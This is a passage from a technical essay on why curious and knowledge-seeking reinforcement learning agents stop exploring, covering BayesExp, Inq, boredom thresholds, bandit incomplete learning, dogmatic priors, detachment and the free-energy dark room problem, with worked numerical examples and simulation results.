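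Planning further ahead never makes the agent stop contact sooner, as long as it can abandon a plan halfway. A single contact counts as a plan, so whenever one is worth its cost *c* to a short-sighted agent, the planner has at least as good a reason to make contact. The planner may also accept contacts that are worth less than *c* in themselves because of what they lead to.

The limit of *H*/*c* also applies to the planner. Staying in is worth zero, so the planner never adopts a plan whose expected gain is less than *c* times its expected number of contacts, and the expected gain over its whole life is at most *H*. In the example with 1,024 worlds, the planner may make more contacts than the short-sighted agent, but the expected number is still at most 100.

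### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau and others have designed idealised agents whose only goal is knowledge. An early version, the entropy-seeking agent, maximises surprisal, so it can get stuck observing noise. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau admits that the agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

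*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaces surprisal with information gain, and its agent does not treat noise as information. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) distinguishes a world's randomness from the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, and only this uncertainty counts towards *H*.

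According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent are "strongly asymptotically optimal" in computable worlds without randomness, meaning the gap between what the agent achieves and the best it could have achieved shrinks to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that knowledge-seeking agents learn the value of actions they don't take, because they can devote all their effort to exploring. A reward-seeking agent generally learns only the value of its own way of acting. So if a knowledge-seeking agent eventually loses interest in the corridor, it should have good grounds for assigning the corridor a low value.

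Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids traps it could never escape, because in a trap it would lose all the information it expected to gain elsewhere. For the same reason, it presumably wouldn't lock itself in the room while it still expected to learn something beyond it. Once it expects to learn nothing more outside, it has no reason to keep the door usable.

### BayesExp and its falling threshold

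Most agents need to collect task reward as well as information. The best-known ideal agent of this kind is AIXI, which considers all computable worlds and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Aslanides and colleagues report that it does not explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. It explores when exploring seems likely to pay, and if its prior is wrong about that, it may never collect the evidence that would correct it. (A "dogmatic" prior can even make it stick to one given policy.)

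BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to such an agent. At each decision, the agent compares the information it could expect to gain with a threshold ε, which falls towards zero over time. If the expected gain is higher, it starts a burst of exploration. Otherwise, it takes one step in pursuit of reward. Each burst lasts for the "effective horizon", the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the weight the agent gives to its future remains, so bursts get longer as the threshold falls. An agent that discounts each step by 1 percent explores for 230 steps when ε is 0.1 and for 459 when ε is 0.01.

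BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning its shortfall, averaged over its lifetime, goes to zero, though it may still do badly sometimes. Lattimore and Hutter (2014) prove in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* that carefully combining a reward-seeking policy with an exploring one also achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee on how much experience the agent needs.

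Because the threshold falls over time, an agent that has withdrawn can start exploring again without any news from outside. Suppose it has stayed in the room since the expected gain from the corridor fell to 0.01 bits. Its beliefs don't change while it stays in, but the threshold eventually drops below 0.01 bits and it goes out. A fixed penalty for contact never drops this way.

### Inq and random expeditions

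Cohen and colleagues' agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It considers "expeditions" of every length *m*, each being the plan that would teach it most in *m* steps. At each step, its probability of taking the action that a particular expedition calls for is

ρ = min { 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)), η*V* }

where *V* is the information gain the agent expects from the expedition and η is a constant set by the designer. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. If the agent doesn't explore, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

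Inq doesn't commit to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition three times in a row. The probability is at most 1/36 each time, so at most 1 in 46,656 overall. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent that regularly got stuck in long expeditions would lose too much reward.

The proof rests on the entropy limit. Since the total information to be gained is finite, the probability of exploring goes to zero. *V* sets that probability, so *V* must also go to zero, even for the most informative expeditions. The agent then predicts the results of every course of action almost perfectly and can choose the best. Inq is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, including random ones, provided that it does not become more far-sighted over time. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic agent can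 achieve this. A random agent has an advantage because its probability of exploring can go to zero while it still explores infinitely often. If the probability at step *t* is 1/*t*, for example, it explores on average about 7.5 times in the first thousand steps and 14.4 times in the first million.

Inq stays in the room for good only if its expected gain from a look is exactly zero, so it has no no-contact equilibrium while it expects to learn anything. If the expected gain stays at 0.01 and η is 1, Inq looks with a probability of 1 percent at each step, so it waits about 100 steps on average.

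The table compares the rules on the unknown coin. It gives approximate numbers of tosses, calculated from the formula 1/(2*n*), for simplified versions of the two agents that decide on one toss at a time. The comparison is only an illustration, because the coin has infinite entropy and Inq's proof therefore does not cover it.

| Rule for tossing the coin | Tosses by step 10,000 | Tosses by step 1,000,000 |
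|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 0.01 nats | 50 | 50 |
| BayesExp, with a threshold of 1/√*t* nats at step *t* | 50 | 500 |
| Inq, with η = 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

BayesExp and Inq keep tossing because their rules include no penalty for a toss. If the true penalty is 0.01 nats per toss, every toss after about the fiftieth gives the agent less information than that. A designer who uses either rule to prevent withdrawal is accepting a net loss on these later tosses.

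Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and with Thompson sampling, which picks a world at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. Across 50 simulations in a 10-by-10 grid with one source of reward, all three did about equally well. In a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, probably because they always had an incentive to visit new cells. The tests measured reward, so they don't show when exploration faded.

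Asymptotic optimality is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step is asymptotically optimal, because it receives zero reward from then on whatever it does. The same would apply to an agent that locked itself in the room forever, since no agent could do better from inside. Catt (2022) shows in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that every asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, and proposes a more cautious agent, Mentee, that asks a human mentor for advice less and less often.

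### Boredom as a threshold

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, propose a much simpler rule for animals and programs. The agent keeps track of the value *E* of the information it just gained and the task reward *R* it just received. It seeks reward if

*R* ≥ *E* − η

and otherwise it seeks information. The η here has nothing to do with Inq's constant. Peterson and Verstynen call it boredom, and it works like a contact cost. The agent explores only if *E* is greater than *R* + η, so the price of information is the task reward it would forgo plus a fixed amount.

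The agent stops because of this fixed amount, η. Without task reward, an agent with η at zero would toss the unknown coin forever, because it always learns a little. With η at 0.01 nats, it stops after about 50 tosses. Peterson and Verstynen assume, as an axiom about learning, that *E* will fall below η in a finite time. They also acknowledge that they can't derive the best value of η for a given problem, so the most important number for predicting withdrawal has to be found by trial and error.

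The rule can end contact permanently. If task rewards are never negative and reward-seeking teaches the agent nothing new, the agent will not explore again once *E* falls below η. Contact could also end too soon, because the rule uses the last gain rather than the expected next one. One observation that teaches the agent little may end its exploration even if the next would have taught it more. Both points are inferences from the rule as written.

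In Peterson and Verstynen's simulations, the rule did as well as standard methods or slightly better on most tasks. It did much better on a task with ten choices where the best one looked worse during the first 20 trials, and the other methods did little better than chance. But every task required the agent to choose something at each step, so an agent that had lost interest in learning could not withdraw and went on collecting reward.

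*Until it bores me* proposes that infants stay with a familiar category of things as long as their learning progress is above a boredom threshold, and return to random exploration when it drops below. In an agent built this way, boredom would lead to more contact with unfamiliar things instead of ending contact.

### Learners that are not Bayesian

The proofs all concern agents that update their beliefs perfectly over a complete list of possible worlds. Inq can't be computed in its general form, and Aslanides and colleagues stress that none of these universal agents are meant as practical algorithms. Approximate versions work in small grids, but most curious agents are neural networks that don't keep a list of worlds.

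The coin formula is hard to apply to a neural network. A model with *d* unknown quantities typically gains about *d*/(2*n*) nats from its next observation, if each observation gives information about all of them. If contact ends when the expected gain falls below 0.01 nats, a network with a million adjustable weights would stop after 50 million observations. This number has little practical meaning, because the weights are not a million separate facts about the world and ordinary training doesn't track how uncertain each one is.

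Total learning progress is also limited, and calculating the limit doesn't require a prior. In the earlier example, the error on the corridor started at 4 and each visit carried a penalty of 0.05, so improvement could offset the penalty for at most 4/0.05 = 80 visits. The agent stopped after 20. The limit holds only if the network doesn't forget. If learning about the library makes the network's predictions about the corridor worse, the agent can earn the same progress a second time, and the total is no longer limited.

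A network's contact will probably decline in a fixed world, since its gains usually shrink as it learns. None of these theorems predicts when contact will end.

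## Checking whether an agent stopped too soon

A curious agent that has stopped all outside contact cannot tell whether it stopped too soon, so whoever relies on it has to judge that.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, by Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), describes a justified stop using the example of someone reading a mystery novel. The reader wonders how a dark splash got onto a white wall, and on the next page a waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup at it. The reader's curiosity about the splash ends at once, even if other questions remain. Ady and colleagues call this "cessation when satisfied" and add that the answer satisfies the reader only if the reader trusts the waiter. A reader who trusts a lying waiter stops just as readily, so being satisfied doesn't show that the stop was justified.

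### Incomplete learning

Economists studied this problem before anyone built curious agents. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), a seller does not know how demand depends on price. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", and sees only what the chosen arm pays. Here each price is an arm. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn eventually how demand depends on price. With a finite set of prices, the seller generally is not. McLennan later found the same failure, which he called incomplete learning, with a continuous range of prices.

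These sellers reason correctly. They value early profits more than later ones, so an experiment that pays off slowly may not be worth its cost. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) show that under general conditions beliefs settle, though not always on the truth, and that learning everything is the best policy only in some cases.

Harrison and colleagues give an example with two possible demand models. At price *p*, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9*p* under model A and 0.8 − 0.3*p* under model B. Suppose the seller gives B a probability of two thirds and always picks the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer. The seller's expected demand is 1 − 0.5*p*, so the best price is 1. At that price, the probability of a sale is one half under both models. Neither a sale nor a refusal favors either model, so the seller's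 belief stays at two thirds forever.

By the same arithmetic, the best price is 0.78 if A is true and 1.33 if B is true, so the seller loses 6 to 8 percent of the possible profit. The seller meets a new customer every day but learns nothing about demand. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts at a different price can also drift towards an uninformative one like this. A seller who always chooses prices at which the models' predictions differ by some minimum amount learns the truth exponentially fast.

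### Abandoning the better option

In the room example, suppose staying in always gives a reward of 0.5. Going out gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 0.7. The agent doesn't know this probability and starts with a uniform belief, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The calculation below is a worked example, not a published result.

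After *s* successes and *f* failures, Bayes' rule gives the agent an estimate of

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

for the next try. The estimate starts at 0.5, a tie with staying in, and the agent breaks the tie by going out. The estimate falls below 0.5 as soon as failures exceed successes. The agent then stays in, and because staying in produces no further successes or failures, the estimate never changes again.

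To find how often this happens, let *x* be the probability that failures ever get ahead by one. The first try fails with probability 0.3, and the agent leaves at once. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, which puts successes one ahead. Failures then have to catch up by one, which has probability *x*, and then gain one more, which again has probability *x*. Therefore

*x* = 0.3 + 0.7*x*²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.3/0.7. The solution can't be 1, which would mean that the agent always leaves, because successes outnumber failures in the long run and some agents never fall behind. So *x* is 0.3/0.7, which means that about 43 percent of such agents abandon the better option for good and lose an average of 0.2 at every later step.

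This agent seeks task reward, so the example shows the trap, not curiosity itself. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, a 2020 paper, describes the same choice between a sure option and an unknown one. If the agent's rule depends only on its current beliefs, once it picks the sure option it will keep picking it, because that option gives no information that would change those beliefs. The paper also observes that many bandit algorithms ignore an option that never pays best, because they do not account for the information it could provide.

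A short, unlucky record is the sign that an agent stopped too soon. In the example, 30 of the 43 agents stop after a single failure, and about nine in ten stop within five tries. An agent whose only try failed still sees a 25 percent chance that going out is the better option, whereas after 15 successes in 50 tries it would put that chance well below 1 percent. An agent can therefore tell that it has little evidence, but not whether its conclusion is wrong.

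### Would more curiosity have helped?

In the 43 percent example, more curiosity at the start would have helped a great deal. The outside option is a coin of unknown bias. An agent rewarded for information gain, with a contact cost of 0.01 nats, would toss it about 50 times. If the agent switched to seeking task reward only after those tosses, its chance of ever abandoning the better option would be about 0.2 percent.

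Extra tries at the start help much less if the options are nearly equal. If going out succeeds 52 percent of the time, the reward-seeking agent abandons it with probability 0.48/0.52, or 92 percent, and 50 tries at the start reduce this only to about 75 percent. The mistake also matters much less, since the agent loses only 0.02 per step.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products and buy the one that looks better. Together they behave like a single agent that never explores deliberately. The customers may be optimistic, meaning they add a bonus to each product's average rating that is larger for products with fewer reviews. This bonus works much like the visit-count bonus β/√*N*.

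The probability that nearly all customers end up with the worse product falls exponentially as they become more optimistic, but no fixed level of optimism brings it to zero. To remove this failure, optimism has to grow with the logarithm of the number of customers. If customers are pessimistic, to any degree, the failure is about as likely as if they had no bias. A small share of optimists helps everyone, because the others read their reviews. Banihashem and colleagues extend the result to Bayesian agents with the kind of belief used in the 43 percent example.

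### Why the agent cannot tell

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, by Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), explains exactly when an agent that never explores on purpose can get stuck. The explanation rests on what they call a decoy, a false model of the world that correctly predicts the payoff of the option it ranks best, even though another option is actually better. An agent that adopts a decoy keeps choosing that option and getting the payoff it expected, so it never sees evidence against the model.

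In the 43 percent example, "going out succeeds a third of the time" is a decoy because, if it were true, staying in would be the best option and would pay 0.5, which is what it actually pays. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists, the agent has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck on it forever. If no decoy exists, the agent eventually stops choosing the worse option. For example, suppose the agent knows that the two options together are worth 1.2. Since staying in pays 0.5, the agent can work out that going out is worth 0.7 without trying it.

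Such helpful knowledge is uncommon. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) concludes from this line of work that ordinary bandits typically have a positive probability of lasting failure.

The problem seems worse for a purely curious agent, although this is an inference from the definition of a decoy. Staying in a fully learned room earns an intrinsic reward of zero whether the corridor contains a library or a blank wall. Every model in which the outside is too dull to justify the contact cost therefore predicts the agent's experience perfectly. The agent could discover that such a model is false only if it knew something that linked the room to the corridor, or heard a sound through the wall.

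### Dogmatic priors

The agent in the 43 percent example tried the door, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's prior can keep it from ever doing so. Their proof is about the ideal agent AIXI, with rewards between 0 and 1, and works for any computable policy the prior's designer picks, such as "stay in the room".

The construction adds a special world to an ordinary prior. As long as the agent stays in, its observations in the special world match the ordinary prior's predictions. Once the agent opens the door, the special world gives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior gives the special world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. After normalizing these weights, the agent's probability for the special world is 1/(1 + ε).

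With ε at 0.1, that probability is 91 percent. Opening the door is then worth at most 0.09, even if the outside is perfect when it isn't hell, so staying in is the better choice as long as it is worth more than 0.1. The agent's belief in hell does not weaken while it stays in, because both parts of the prior predict exactly the same experiences there. It would therefore leave only if the value it expected from staying fell to 0.1 or below.

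Leike and Hutter say that an added exploration component or some optimism can relieve the problem, so more curiosity would have helped here. This prior would probably not keep a purely curious agent in the room once it had learned everything there. By opening the door, the agent would learn whether hell exists, which is worth 0.44 bits on these beliefs, and it would give up no information because it has nothing left to learn inside.

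A curious agent is more likely to be kept inside by a near-certain belief that the outside is dull. The agent that was 99.9 percent sure the corridor was empty expected to gain 0.011 bits by looking, but it needed to expect at least 0.05 before it would look. It would go out if it valued information five times as much. If it were 100 percent sure, it would expect to gain nothing, so no multiple would be enough.

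*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) shows on a small scale how an agent's prior affects when it stops exploring. Approximate versions of AIXI searched a 10-by-10 grid with one reward dispenser. One agent assumed there was exactly one dispenser, so it had no reason to keep exploring after finding it. Another treated the cells as independent, so it learned nothing about the other cells when it found the dispenser. It kept exploring and collected less reward. The first agent was right to stop, but only because its assumption was true. If the grid had contained a second, better dispenser, it would presumably have stopped at the same point.

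Aslanides also shows the opposite failure, in which a knowledge-seeking agent that treated the cells separately still had an incentive to explore after 200 steps, long after it had visited every cell it could reach. Under its model, *n* visits to an empty cell raise the probability that the cell is empty to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which never reaches 1.

To recognise a dogmatic stop, an observer can check whether the agent's beliefs about the outside have changed since before its first action. If they haven't and the agent has no recorded visits there, it stopped entirely because of its prior. The prior may still be right, because some doors do lead somewhere terrible. It may be wiser to send a cheap sensor through first than to make the agent bolder.

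### Detachment

An agent that explores eagerly can still stop too soon if it uses up the bonus along a route before it reaches the end. Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues named this problem detachment in 2019, when they introduced Go-Explore, an algorithm for games with very rare rewards.

An agent with a visit-count bonus might start in a hall between two long wings. It explores the near half of the left wing, then wanders into the right wing and stays there until the bonus runs out. To reach the unexplored far half of the left wing, it must cross the near half again. If this takes ten steps, each with a penalty of 0.05 and a remaining bonus of 0.02, the crossing loses 0.3 in total. First seeing the far half would give a reward of 1, so the trip is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and an agent that remembers the far half will go. But a neural network that has trained for a long time on the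 right wing may no longer predict any reward beyond the near half. It then predicts only the loss of 0.3, so the agent stays where it is.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks a promising one, returns there without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record. In these first experiments it returned by loading a saved state of the game, which a robot in a real building could not do. A later version learned to return by playing. The scores are good evidence that returning to a frontier helps, but they come from comparisons of whole algorithms, so we can't tell from them how much of the earlier failure was due to detachment.

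Detachment leaves a clear trace in the agent's history: many visits along a route, few at its end, and an exit that the agent saw but never used. A larger starting bonus would delay the problem but not fix it. If the bonus were three times as large, each dull step would earn 0.06, slightly more than the step penalty, so the agent would stay there longer and might reach the far half by chance. But each visit would still lower the bonus, and the agent would still have forgotten what lay beyond.

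### A world that changes after the stop

An agent's decision to stop may be right at first but wrong later. In the simplest bandit problems, an option doesn't change while the agent isn't trying it, and neither does the agent's belief about it. Theorists call a problem "restless" if options can also change while the agent isn't trying them, and these problems are generally much harder to solve.

Suppose going out succeeds only 30 percent of the time. The agent tries it 50 times, succeeds 15 times and sensibly stays in. A month later, someone refills the library and the success rate rises to 90 percent. The agent's belief was accurate when it stopped but is now badly out of date. This was not a premature stop by the definition used here, because going out wasn't worthwhile at the time, but the agent's ignorance does just as much harm.

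An observer needs dated records to tell whether an agent stopped too soon or the world changed after it stopped. If the agent's beliefs match the outside world as it was on the day it stopped, but not as it is now, the world has changed. If they did not match even then, the agent stopped too soon.

More curiosity at the start would not have helped and could have done harm. If the agent assumes that the outside never changes, it gives old tries as much weight as new ones. After 50 tries with 15 successes, it would need more than 20 successes in a row to change its decision. If it had explored ten times as much, with 150 successes in 500 tries, it would need more than 200. Even if someone made this agent go out once a day, it might take most of a year to learn that the library was worth visiting.

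The agent's incentive to look outside doesn't grow while it stays in. It would grow if the agent's model allowed for the outside to change, or if the agent received a bonus that increased with the time since its last visit.

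## Agents that minimise surprise and the dark room problem

A curious agent withdraws only after it has run short of things it expects to learn. An agent that tries to avoid surprise seems to have a reason to withdraw from the start, because a dark, silent room holds no surprises. The dark room problem is the question of why people and animals don't find such a room and stay there if brains work by minimising surprise, as some neuroscientists believe. It is the best-studied argument for withdrawal. Most of the debate is about living creatures and applies to curious programs only by analogy, but a few researchers have also analysed the problem for artificial agents.

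### Surprise, free energy and expected free energy

The dark room problem is an objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things survive by avoiding surprise. Surprise here means the surprisal introduced earlier, −log *p*(*o* | *m*), for an observation *o* and an agent with model *m*. If the model gives darkness a probability of 0.99 and light a probability of 0.01, darkness has a surprisal of 0.014 bits and a flash of light has 6.6 bits.

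To calculate surprise exactly, an agent would have to consider every hidden cause an observation might have, which is usually too much work. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate from its current beliefs *q* about the hidden cause *h*:

*F* = KL[ *q*(*h*) ‖ *p*(*h*) ] + E[ −log *p*(*o* | *h*) ]

The first term measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior, and the second measures how badly those beliefs explain the observation. *F* is never lower than the surprise, and equals it when the agent has updated its beliefs perfectly.

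For example, an agent gives even odds that someone is in the corridor. It expects to hear a sound with probability 0.9 if someone is there and 0.1 if not. It then hears a sound, which carries 1 bit of surprise. If the agent keeps its even odds, its free energy is 1.74 bits. If it raises the probability that someone is there to 0.9, as Bayes' rule requires, its free energy falls to 1 bit. No other change of belief can lower its free energy further, so the agent can reduce its surprise only by acting to change what it hears next.

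To choose an action, the agent has to look ahead. Active inference, the part of the theory that deals with action, uses expected free energy. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, split it into one term for preferred outcomes and two for information, about the present state of the world and about its rules. With the two information terms combined, it is

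*G* = E[ −log *p*(*o* | *C*) ] − expected information gain

where *C* stands for the agent's preferences. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *G*. The theory writes preferences as probabilities, so an agent that prefers warmth treats warmth as likely and cold as surprising. The second part is the information gain from earlier sections. Because the agent subtracts it, a plan that promises to teach it something scores better.

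### Friston's answer

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Thornton poses a dilemma for the theory that agents minimise surprise. If agents have no expectations beyond the frequencies of their sensory data, they should go to the nearest dark room and never move again. If they may have any expectations, the theory fits whatever they do and is true by definition.

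Friston replies that critics have confused the unpredictability of sensory signals, *H*(*s*), with the average surprise of those signals to an agent with model *m*, *H*(*s* | *m*). The first is low in any dark room, but the second is low there only if the agent expects darkness. An agent that expects light 90 percent of the time gets 3.3 bits of surprise from each dark moment and 0.15 from each light one, so it leaves. Cave animals stay because they evolved to expect caves. Friston accepts that this is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, in which the fit are those that survive.

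Clark finds the answer "a little bit too accommodating", because it fits a huge range of lifestyles. Thornton adds that the theory relies on each creature's particular expectations without explaining them.

The answer also works only if the agent doesn't learn to expect darkness. Suppose it expects light because it has recorded nine light moments and one dark one, and it keeps updating this record. After eight more dark moments the counts are equal, and after one more the agent expects darkness. An agent that learns this quickly adapts to the room if anything delays its exit.

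*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) separates the question of why creatures avoid dark rooms from why they actively explore. Friston's answer addresses only the first, because an agent that expects light could meet that expectation by switching on a lamp, without exploring.

### Sun and Firestone's objection and the replies

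In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection to predictive processing, the view that the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. They rejected the reply that hunger would drive a person out, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict and so creates little error.

Sun and Firestone grant that Friston's answer gets the agent out of the dark room. But they say that either people don't really predict their own habit of leaving dark rooms, or such predictions can explain any behaviour. One could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still. Sun and Firestone compare this explanation to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

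They also ask why an agent would act to make a failed prediction come true when it could revise the prediction instead. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the error by fetching water or by no longer predicting the drink, and the second may be easier. Making the prediction impossible to revise doesn't help much, because people who fast or go on hunger strike apparently do revise it.

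The objection that the explanation is empty matters less for a program, because its designer can write down its preferences in advance and check whether it follows them. It still matters whether experience can revise those preferences, because a program that learns them may come to prefer whatever the dark room provides.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), reply that leaving the dark room raises prediction error now but lowers it later, so an agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period has to explore. They stress that the information term in expected free energy follows from the mathematics and wasn't added to rescue the theory. They concede that their account may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and that the free-energy principle is a framework and not itself a testable hypothesis.

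In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue instead that creatures predict good outcomes, such as adequate blood sugar even in a famine, and then act to make them true. Whether a creature acts on a prediction or revises it depends on how firmly it holds that prediction (the prediction's "precision"). A hunger striker, for example, has temporarily given more weight to a social or political expectation than to a bodily one. They add that creatures expect to keep reducing their prediction errors, which makes rich environments more attractive than dark rooms. This motive resembles a reward for learning progress, so it should also weaken as learning slows.

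Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), describes a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip, a thermostat and everything else the body expects. They argue that a person would still want to leave. If that is because people also predict seeing friends and going on hikes, then "optimistic" just means "desired", and the theory relies on the desires it was meant to do without. People may also try to prevent what they pessimistically predict, as when someone who expects to drink too much asks friends to stop them. Against Seth and colleagues, they object that "the long term" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and that a dying patient who takes a last exciting trip is not doing so to improve later predictions.

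People would leave the Homeostatic Room, which is a problem for the theory as an account of people. But this doesn't undermine the prediction that a surprise-minimising program would stay. A program whose only preferences are for steady power and a normal temperature may already be in such a room.

In *Predictive Processing*, the philosopher Klein (2020) sides with Sun and Firestone on motivation and questions whether brains could run on error signals alone. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the signal to the higher levels of your brain indicates only that their prediction was wrong, it will take many guesses to arrive at "elephant". If the signal specifies the whole difference between the prediction and the elephant, it needs about as much capacity as a description of the elephant would. Klein asks for mechanisms that work within the brain's limits on speed and energy,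 not just mathematics that fits behaviour. This is a good reason to doubt the theory as an account of biological brains, but it doesn't affect what a program built to minimise expected free energy would do.

A year earlier, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) had offered a different explanation in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. Using a simulated active-inference agent, they propose that the paradox comes mainly from the old belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent whose model is biased towards what it needs would not come to accept darkness as normal. This solution seems less available to a curious agent, because its designer rewards it for making its model more accurate.

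### When the curiosity reply stops working

Seth and colleagues' reply holds only while the agent has uncertainty it could resolve. Once the expected information gain is close to zero, the agent chooses actions based on its preferences alone.

Suppose the room is always quiet and the corridor is noisy half the time. An agent that prefers quiet gives it a preference probability of 0.8, so quiet counts as 0.32 bits of surprise and noise as 2.32. Staying in then has a *G* of 0.32. The *G* of going out is the average surprise, 1.32, minus whatever the agent expects to learn from what it sees there. The agent has no preference about what it sees. The table gives *G* in bits for this agent and two others. Each agent chooses the option with the lower *G*.

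| Agent | Stay in | Go out, expecting to learn 2 bits | Go out, expecting to learn 0.5 bits | Go out, expecting to learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers quiet (0.8) | 0.32 | −0.68 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| No preference (0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prefers noise (0.2 for quiet) | 2.32 | −0.68 | 0.82 | 1.32 |

The agent that prefers quiet goes out as long as it expects to learn more than 1 bit, so its preference has the same effect as a 1-bit penalty on each contact. An agent can't expect to learn more in total than its initial uncertainty, so if this one starts with 10 bits of uncertainty about a fixed world, it can expect to make at most ten trips, however far ahead it plans. A longer planning horizon may therefore delay the withdrawal that Sun and Firestone describe, but won't prevent it.

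The agent without preferences ends up with a tie between staying in and going out, and any penalty for opening the door then keeps it in. A preference keeps an agent in contact with the outside only if the room can't satisfy it. The agent that prefers noise keeps going out even when it has nothing left to learn. But if someone leaves a radio on in the room, staying in has a *G* of only 0.32, and this agent also stays in once it expects to learn less than 1 bit outside.

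### Simulated agents

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested agents in a maze with a single exit, on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. One agent, SMIRL, minimises surprise directly by earning reward for being in states that are probable under its model of the current episode. The share of episodes in which it reached the exit, measured as a running average, never exceeded 1 percent. Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute this to the dark room problem, and point out that Friston's answer to it depends on built-in expectations, which an agent without preferences doesn't have. In a second grid, where butterflies moved at random, SMIRL caught 2.71 per episode, slightly more than a random walker's 2.29. Minimising surprise can therefore lead to useful activity when the environment keeps changing.

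The paper's own agent, PRIME, receives a novelty bonus based on visit counts and a penalty for randomness, and has no other preferences. At its best it reached the maze exit 79 percent of the time, but by the end of training it did so 4 percent of the time. The other curious agents reached 100 percent at their best, but their success rates also collapsed. An agent rewarded for reaching the exit was still at 100 percent at the end of training in 14 of 15 runs.

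Furutanpey and Dustdar consider PRIME's collapse consistent with their proof that, under certain assumptions, the information term vanishes once the agent has learned its surroundings, leaving only the penalty. In the room example, such an agent would get zero from a silent room and less than zero from a noisy corridor, so it should stay in the room. The collapse is some of the most direct evidence that trained curious agents lose interest in a way out, but it doesn't show that they would break off contact, because the experiment measured how often they reached the exit, not whether they stopped moving.

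In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) derive a dark room from their agent's equations. A projective simulation agent stores its memory as a graph and deliberates by taking a random walk through it. The FEPS agent rewards itself for correct predictions and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(ζ*G*), where the designer sets ζ. In active inference ζ is normally negative, which favours actions with a low *G*.

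Before the agent gets a task, it has a "wandering" phase in which it prefers whatever its model already predicts on average across its actions. With this preference, *G* equals the information gain, so an agent that minimises *G* avoids information and stays where it expects the least surprise. Making ζ positive fixes this because the agent then favours actions with higher *G*. For example, if *G* is 0 for staying and 1 for exploring, the agent explores about 5 percent of the time when ζ is −3 and 95 percent when it is +3.

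Pazem and colleagues derived this dark room but didn't simulate it, because they ran their wandering agents only with ζ between 0 and 3. The nearest result comes from agents with a target in a 3-by-3 grid. For these agents, *G* includes the target, so a positive ζ discourages exploration. With ζ at +3, they averaged only 28 correct predictions in a row, compared with 69 at the best settings. Pazem and colleagues suggest that these agents may have had no incentive to leave the region they could predict.

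Making ζ positive may not keep a fully informed agent in contact for long. The "information gain" in this formula measures how much the agent's expectations after one action differ from its average expectations across all its actions, much like the gap *D* between Yu and colleagues' thrower and catcher. It doesn't measure how much the agent still has to learn. If four equally likely actions lead with certainty to four different places, each scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits, even when the model is perfect. The agent then chooses among them at random. It would keep moving but have no reason to prefer going out to staying in, and a small penalty for contact would be enough to keep it in.

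### Does every reward have its own dark room?

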